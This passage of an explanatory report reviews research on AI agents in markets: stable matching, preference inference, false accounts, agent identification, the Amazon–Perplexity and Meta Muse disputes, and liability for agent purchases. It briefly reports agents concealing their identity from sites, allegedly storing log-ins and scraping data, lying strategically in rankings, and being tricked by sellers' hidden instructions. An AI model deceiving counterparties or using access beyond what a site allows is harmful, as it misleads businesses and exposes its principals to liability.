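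The slides include no test of the three rules. The closest evidence comes from Paliskara and colleagues, who prevented agents from placing a group food order until they had read their messages. This fixed more failed orders than running the task again. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped with the shared budget.

### Matching without haggling

A market can also replace negotiation with an algorithm that matches participants using rankings they submit. Shahidi and colleagues think the most important effect of agents may be to make such designs practical. Their main example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose that three applicants and three employers, each with one job, rank each other as follows.

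| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Bakery | Depot |
| Ben | Clinic | Depot | Bakery |
| Cai | Bakery | Clinic | Depot |
| Clinic | Cai | Ben | Ana |
| Bakery | Ana | Cai | Ben |
| Depot | Ana | Ben | Cai |

Each applicant applies to their first-choice employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next employer on their lists.

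| Round | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to the clinic, Cai to the bakery | The clinic keeps Ben and rejects Ana; the bakery keeps Cai |
| 2 | Ana to the bakery | The bakery keeps Ana and rejects Cai |
| 3 | Cai to the clinic | The clinic keeps Cai and rejects Ben |
| 4 | Ben to the depot | The depot keeps Ben, and the process ends |

The outcome is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than the match they got. Ben would prefer the clinic, but the clinic prefers Cai. If employers had made final decisions in the first round, the bakery would have hired Cai and left Ana with the depot, even though Ana and the bakery would have preferred each other. Applicants also cannot gain by lying about their rankings, but employers sometimes can, and a capable agent might look for profitable lies on their behalf.

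Ranking 50 jobs can take more than 200 pairwise comparisons, and large job boards list many thousands. Shahidi and co-authors say that platforms such as Upwork and Tinder therefore rely on simpler recommendations that show everyone the same "best" options, which often leaves matches unstable or people unmatched. An agent that had learned its principal's tastes could write the long ranking, and software could run all the matching rounds in milliseconds.

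The matches depend heavily on the agent getting the ranking right. Suppose Ana's agent mistakenly ranks the depot above the bakery. After the clinic rejects her, she applies to the depot and stays there, so Ben keeps the clinic and Cai keeps the bakery. This one mistake changes all three matches, and Ana and the bakery would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The agent got two of Ana's three pairwise preferences right, which is slightly better than the agents did in Anthropic's book exchange.

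### Turning a description into a ranking

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), three of the chapter's five authors, tested whether a language model can work out such preferences from a short description. For *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, they asked 781 people on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, to describe the kinds of task they liked and disliked. Participants then ranked 50 tasks shown in random order.

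Participants' own rankings were incomplete. Fully sorting a random list of 50 takes about 39 moves, but their final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most people put their favourites at the top and left much of the rest where it was. Teams of MBA students did something similar, though less severely, when they had days to rank 31 companies for a semester-long project.

Rusak and colleagues turned a description into numbers by giving the person's favourite task a value of 1 and the task that seemed to suit them least a value of 0. For every other task, they asked the model to imagine a choice between that task for certain and a lottery that yields the favourite with probability p and the worst task otherwise. The task's value is the p at which the person would be indifferent, so a task worth 0.7 is as good as a 70 per cent chance of the favourite and a 30 per cent chance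 of the worst. The favourite came from the person's own ranking, so the method did not rely on the description alone.

The researchers then simulated markets of 50 people competing for 50 tasks and assigned the tasks in three ways:

- People took turns in random order, each getting the highest task on their own ranking that was still free.
- Each person applied for one task, and chance decided between people who had chosen the same one.
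- An algorithm gave everyone an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each task, using the values from the language model.

Two days later, 704 of the participants came back and chose among the tasks they had been assigned, without knowing which method had produced which. Where tastes rarely overlapped, about 45 per cent chose the task from the single application, which is unsurprising because they had picked it themselves. Where many people wanted the same tasks, participants chose the model-based matches much more often, but they chose the matches based on their own rankings most often. The abstract's statement that participants prefer model-generated matches over simpler alternatives under high congestion is therefore too strong.

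The experiment also changed both the source of the preferences and the method of assignment, so the effect of each is unknown. It did not test deferred acceptance, which the researchers used only in the MBA class. There, students ranked companies by hand and a language model supplied the companies' preferences. Still, many people chose the matches produced from a paragraph of text over the alternatives, and the paragraph, unlike a fixed ranking, can be reused when new jobs appear.

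### Imperfect agents and imperfect people

Annie Liang's *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. Liang represents each personality as a point in a space with many dimensions, and each AI stand-in as a slightly wrong copy of that point. People whose points are closer together are better matches. Under one method of matching, a person meets a few others at random and picks the most compatible. Under the other, a platform compares everyone's stand-ins and pairs the people whose stand-ins fit best.

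Liang proves that meeting some finite number of people in person gives a better expected match than searching an infinite pool of stand-ins. A platform with an infinite pool can find two stand-ins that fit perfectly, but the people they represent still differ because both stand-ins contain errors, which a larger pool doesn't correct. When personality has enough dimensions, meeting just two people is better than using the platform.

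Shahidi and colleagues cite Liang's work and expect people to adopt agents more readily where preferences are simple. A home seller's agent mainly needs to be told how the seller weighs price against speed, while a buyer's agent needs the buyer's preferences about commuting, schools, light, layout and much else. But job search and dating, where the authors hope to use deferred acceptance, also involve complicated preferences.

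In their September draft, Shahidi and colleagues expected better models to misunderstand people less, but thought people might still struggle to say what they want. In the final chapter they are more optimistic and expect agents soon to discover preferences that people have not put into words, for instance by noticing that a buyer keeps favouring houses near parks. The book exchange fits the draft better, because missing information about the participants did more harm there than poor trading.

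Rothschild argues that an agent should be compared with the person or system it would replace, not with a near-omniscient ideal. When an agent fails to infer what its principal wants, he says, the cause is often that the principal doesn't know either. The half-sorted rankings from Prolific and the MBA class support him. For the book exchange, a fair comparison would be a friend's ranking after the same five-minute chat.

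His objection also makes Liang's theorem less applicable in practice, because people in her model learn exactly how compatible they are when they meet, while real people misjudge each other at interviews and on first dates. The theorem also leaves out the time that meetings take. It compares meeting people at random with leaving the whole choice to agents, so it is not an argument against letting agents draw up a shortlist and having people meet those on it before they commit.

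## Identity, verification and access

Caps, rankings and negotiated deals all depend on knowing who the participants are. Agents make this harder, because they can pass for humans and one person can run many of them. Market operators may need to check whether a single human is behind an account, whether that person authorised the agent to act, and whether the other side can hold the person to the deal.

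Whether a market participant is a unique human, is honest, is authorised to act and can pay are separate questions. A swindler can be a unique human, and a firm's purchasing agent can be fully authorised and able to pay without representing any one person. Which questions matter also depends on the market. Advertisers pay for views and clicks, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents can see and click on adverts too, so an advertiser wants to know that a human is there. A shop selling a grill mostly wants to be paid, and may not mind if the customer has several accounts.

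### False accounts and the limits of a cap

In a Sybil attack, one actor creates false identities to pose as many. Suppose a job board lets each account send five applications a month, and each application is worth $3 to the sender. Another account is worth $15, so opening one is profitable if it costs less than that. If an agent can open an account with an email address and ten cents' worth of computing, 20 accounts provide 100 applications for $2. Each additional application is worth less than the last, but opening accounts remains profitable until an application is worth only two cents, so the cap restrains only honest people.

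Opening more accounts does not help anyone avoid an application fee, since someone with 20 accounts pays as much per application as someone with one. Caps and rationed signals depend on identifying users, as do bans and bad reviews, which an offender can escape by opening a new account. Shahidi and colleagues expect false accounts to become harder to detect as agents get better at imitating people.

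### Walled gardens and proof of personhood

One of the two broad remedies the chapter describes is a walled garden, where the platform requires people to log in before they can do anything and excludes those who misbehave. This works only as well as the sign-up process. If each account needs a phone number that costs $5, a cap of five applications per account still fails, because the account is worth $15. A cap of one would work but be useless to most jobseekers. Shahidi and colleagues add that a person can log in properly and then launch an agent that sends spam, and can open another account if the platform bans them.

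The other remedy is an open system with proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a unique human. The chapter's example is World, whose device photographs a person's iris and turns the pattern into a code. The system refuses to enrol anyone whose code matches that of someone already enrolled. People who enrol can then prove to a website that they have done so without revealing who they are. Each site receives its own identifier for each person, so it can spot a second account, but sites cannot track someone by comparing their records.

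Shahidi and colleagues think such systems can prevent Sybil attacks and preserve privacy, but only with mass adoption and a large restructuring of existing systems. A job board that required an iris scan today would turn away most applicants, while one that made the scan optional would still let in false accounts. In 2024, data protection authorities in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop scanning irises.

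People can also lend or sell their identities. If enough enrolled people would do so for $10, false accounts worth $15 each become profitable again. A verified human can also still launch an agent that spams, just as someone with an ordinary log-in can. Proof of personhood doesn't prevent this, but it makes a cap per person enforceable, so proof of personhood and a cap work better together than either does alone.

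### Credentials and reputation

Governments already know who most people are, and may be able to solve the adoption problem. The EU's digital identity wallet is an app that holds official credentials, which are statements about a person that a trusted issuer has signed. The holder can reveal one fact, such as being over 18, and keep the rest private. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026, and requires very large online platforms to accept it when a user asks. Shahidi and colleagues imagine people using such an identity to prove their demographics to an advertiser. Credentials could matter more in hiring, where a verified qualification would still help employers tell applicants apart after AI has made every cover letter equally well tailored.

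Reputation can be attached to an identity in the same way. In the workshop slides, Shahidi and colleagues call today's reputation systems "terrible and essential". Some five-star reviews are fake, others come from people who like everything, and many buyers never leave a review. A buyer may be happy only because the item was half price. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could instead report the price paid, how much the purchase was worth to the buyer above that price, and a numerical description of the buyer's tastes. Another shopper's agent could then give more weight to buyers with similar tastes.

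Such reports would reveal a lot about the people behind them, and the slides make the prediction conditional on solving this privacy problem. The reports would also be as easy to fake as star ratings unless there were a way to verify that each came from a real purchase by a different buyer. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that easily obtained new identities also force people to distrust newcomers, because any newcomer may be a cheat starting again. They suggested giving each person one identifier that could not be replaced. That would help honest newcomers, including freelancers who lose out when employers rely on reviews.

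### Identifying the agent

Even if a site knows that a customer is real, it may not know whether the visitor using the account is the customer, an agent the customer sent, or a thief. Automated visitors have traditionally identified themselves with a label called a user agent, and a site can list the labels it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. But visitors can ignore the file, and anyone can copy a label. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon couldn't use the file to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, because Muse had no user agent to list.

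Shahidi and colleagues expected new conventions to develop, and several companies have proposed them. Under Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare supports, an agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request, so a site can check which operator it came from. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same idea to shopping.

A signature of this kind identifies the operator but doesn't show that the customer wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with signed mandates. A customer might sign an instruction to buy one gas grill for at most $400. The agent presents the instruction when it pays, which gives the seller evidence of what the customer authorised. A mandate can't show that the agent chose well, because a poor grill at $399 would also satisfy it.

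### The case for anonymity

Identification also has drawbacks. In the mid-1960s, Disney bought more than 27,000 acres near Orlando for Walt Disney World through companies that did not carry its name, paying less than $200 an acre on average. If the landowners had known who was buying, each could have held out for a share of the park's future value, and the last to sell could have asked for nearly all of it. Shahidi and colleagues use the case to show how anonymity can prevent price manipulation. An agent could similarly protect ordinary buyers by not revealing how rich or hurried they are.

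Part of Disney's saving came at the sellers' expense, so it was not all a gain to society. But secrecy can also allow purchases that hold-outs would otherwise block. The sellers were paid and had a company they could sue, so they could enforce the deal without knowing the ultimate buyer's name.

The jobseeker who wants to ask about maternity leave could benefit from the same separation. Having agents ask every lawful question works only if all applicants commit to it. With an anonymous credential, an agent could prove that it represents one of the applicants without revealing which. To avoid being flooded with questions, the employer could limit each applicant to ten and still not know who had asked about leave. This would not protect the jobseeker if only one applicant could plausibly have asked, or if the employer's own platform supplied the agent and kept a record.

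Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether to allow one person several personas, and cite *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin worries that a limit of one identity per person would put everything someone does on a site under a single name. An employer or government could then demand to see it, even if cryptography hides it from everyone else. He would rather let people hold several identities, with the total cost of N identities proportional to N².

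On the job board, if the first identity costs $1, two cost $4 in total and eight cost $64. The eighth adds $15, which is what an account is worth, so a cheat would stop at eight identities and 40 applications. This limit is looser than one account per person, but it still caps the number of applications, and an honest person pays only $3 for a second identity. The right limit also depends on how much harm extra identities do. They do little where people pay for everything they take, as Disney did, and much more where each person gets a free allowance of applications, votes or reviews.

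### Whether platforms may refuse agents

A platform may not want an agent on its site even when a real customer has authorised it. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court over Perplexity's browser, Comet, which includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In March 2026, a federal district court in California sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage. It found that an agent's continued access may break the law when the site prohibits it, even if the user has given permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

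On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the resulting injunction, which would have barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the Comet browser runs on the user's own machine and that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. A parallel claim under California law failed for the same reason.

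The ruling is narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly, so a court might treat an agent differently if it runs on and logs in from its maker's servers. If so, the law will favour agents that run in the user's browser, which are also the hardest for a site to tell apart from the user.

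McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on the same page, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. He says that if every site's terms are enforceable, people risk legal trouble by doing ordinary things online, but that Amazon had made its wishes clear and sites need some power to keep out attackers.

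On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to revisit its August decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". But the ruling does not oblige Amazon to let agents in. Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

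Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' log-in details and scrapes account data. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. Amazon argues more broadly that an app offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and accept a refusal, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. The comparison is imperfect, because Muse's users are already Amazon's customers and are sending an agent to use their own accounts. But Meta also has a stake, since it would gain influence over what those customers buy.

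Rothschild argues that a platform might refuse even safe agents to protect its market power. Large platforms hold their position partly because dealing with many separate businesses takes effort, and agents that could talk freely to one another would remove much of that effort. By restricting such communication, platforms can keep switching difficult and take a disproportionate share of the gains. Rothschild adds that an open market would need new ways to ensure quality and safety before people gave up the security of closed platforms.

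One way to distinguish the two motives is to imagine an agent that identifies itself, carries a signed mandate and never handles a password. Such an agent would meet most of Amazon's security objections, but not its complaint that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages. Personalisation can help customers find what they want, but it also lets the shop steer them, so this complaint fits Rothschild's explanation better than Amazon's other objections do.

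Makers of AI agents also have a reason not to disclose them, because a site can block an agent that identifies itself or quote it a worse price. They gain little from disclosure unless the site has promised fair treatment. Amazon asks agents to identify themselves but reserves the right to refuse them, which leaves this incentive unchanged. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and require large platforms to admit those that meet published security standards.

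Shahidi and colleagues say that regulation should mandate interoperability and prevent exclusionary practices. They also recognise that if agents use a platform's data without paying, the platform may invest too little in maintaining its quality. In their September draft, they proposed shared rules, including opt-out registries that agents would have to check, collective licences to pay creators, and audits with penalties. The final chapter omits these proposals and leaves the terms of access to further litigation and regulation.

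### Who answers for the deal

In the slides that Horton presented, Shahidi and colleagues predict that if people can escape commitments by blaming their agents, nobody will let them use agents. A buyer who can disown a purchase has a free option. Suppose an agent books a summer rental for $2,000 in January, and by June similar places cost $1,500. If the traveller can say that the agent acted alone, they will cancel and rebook at the lower price, after the owner has already turned away other guests.

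"Nobody" is probably too strong for ordinary goods. A shop that earns $40 on each completed grill sale and loses $80 on each disowned one makes money if buyers disown fewer than a third of sales, and many shops already accept returns. But lenient shops would attract the buyers most likely to disown purchases, and would have to raise prices or ask for deposits. The prediction is more convincing for rentals, fresh produce and custom work, which the seller may not be able to resell.

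The law gives buyers less room to back out of a contract than the prediction might suggest. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. It is harder to settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The chapter describes this as contested and contrasts negligence, under which people pay if they were careless, with strict liability, under which an agent's developer or deployer pays regardless of fault.

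The paper's main legal example is the EU's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software and its updates and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It entitles people to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. It would help someone whose agent bought a grill that exploded because of a defect, but not someone whose agent overpaid for a working one.

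Signed mandates could be used to divide the losses from bad purchases. A buyer would be bound by any purchase within the mandate, even a disappointing one. A seller who accepted an order outside the mandate would bear the loss, because the seller could have checked it. A seller who tricked the agent with hidden instructions could not enforce the sale. These rules would prevent the free option in the rental example, but buyers would still bear the loss when their agent simply bargained badly. In Anthropic's staff marketplace, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and did not seem to notice, so few of them would have known they had anything to claim.
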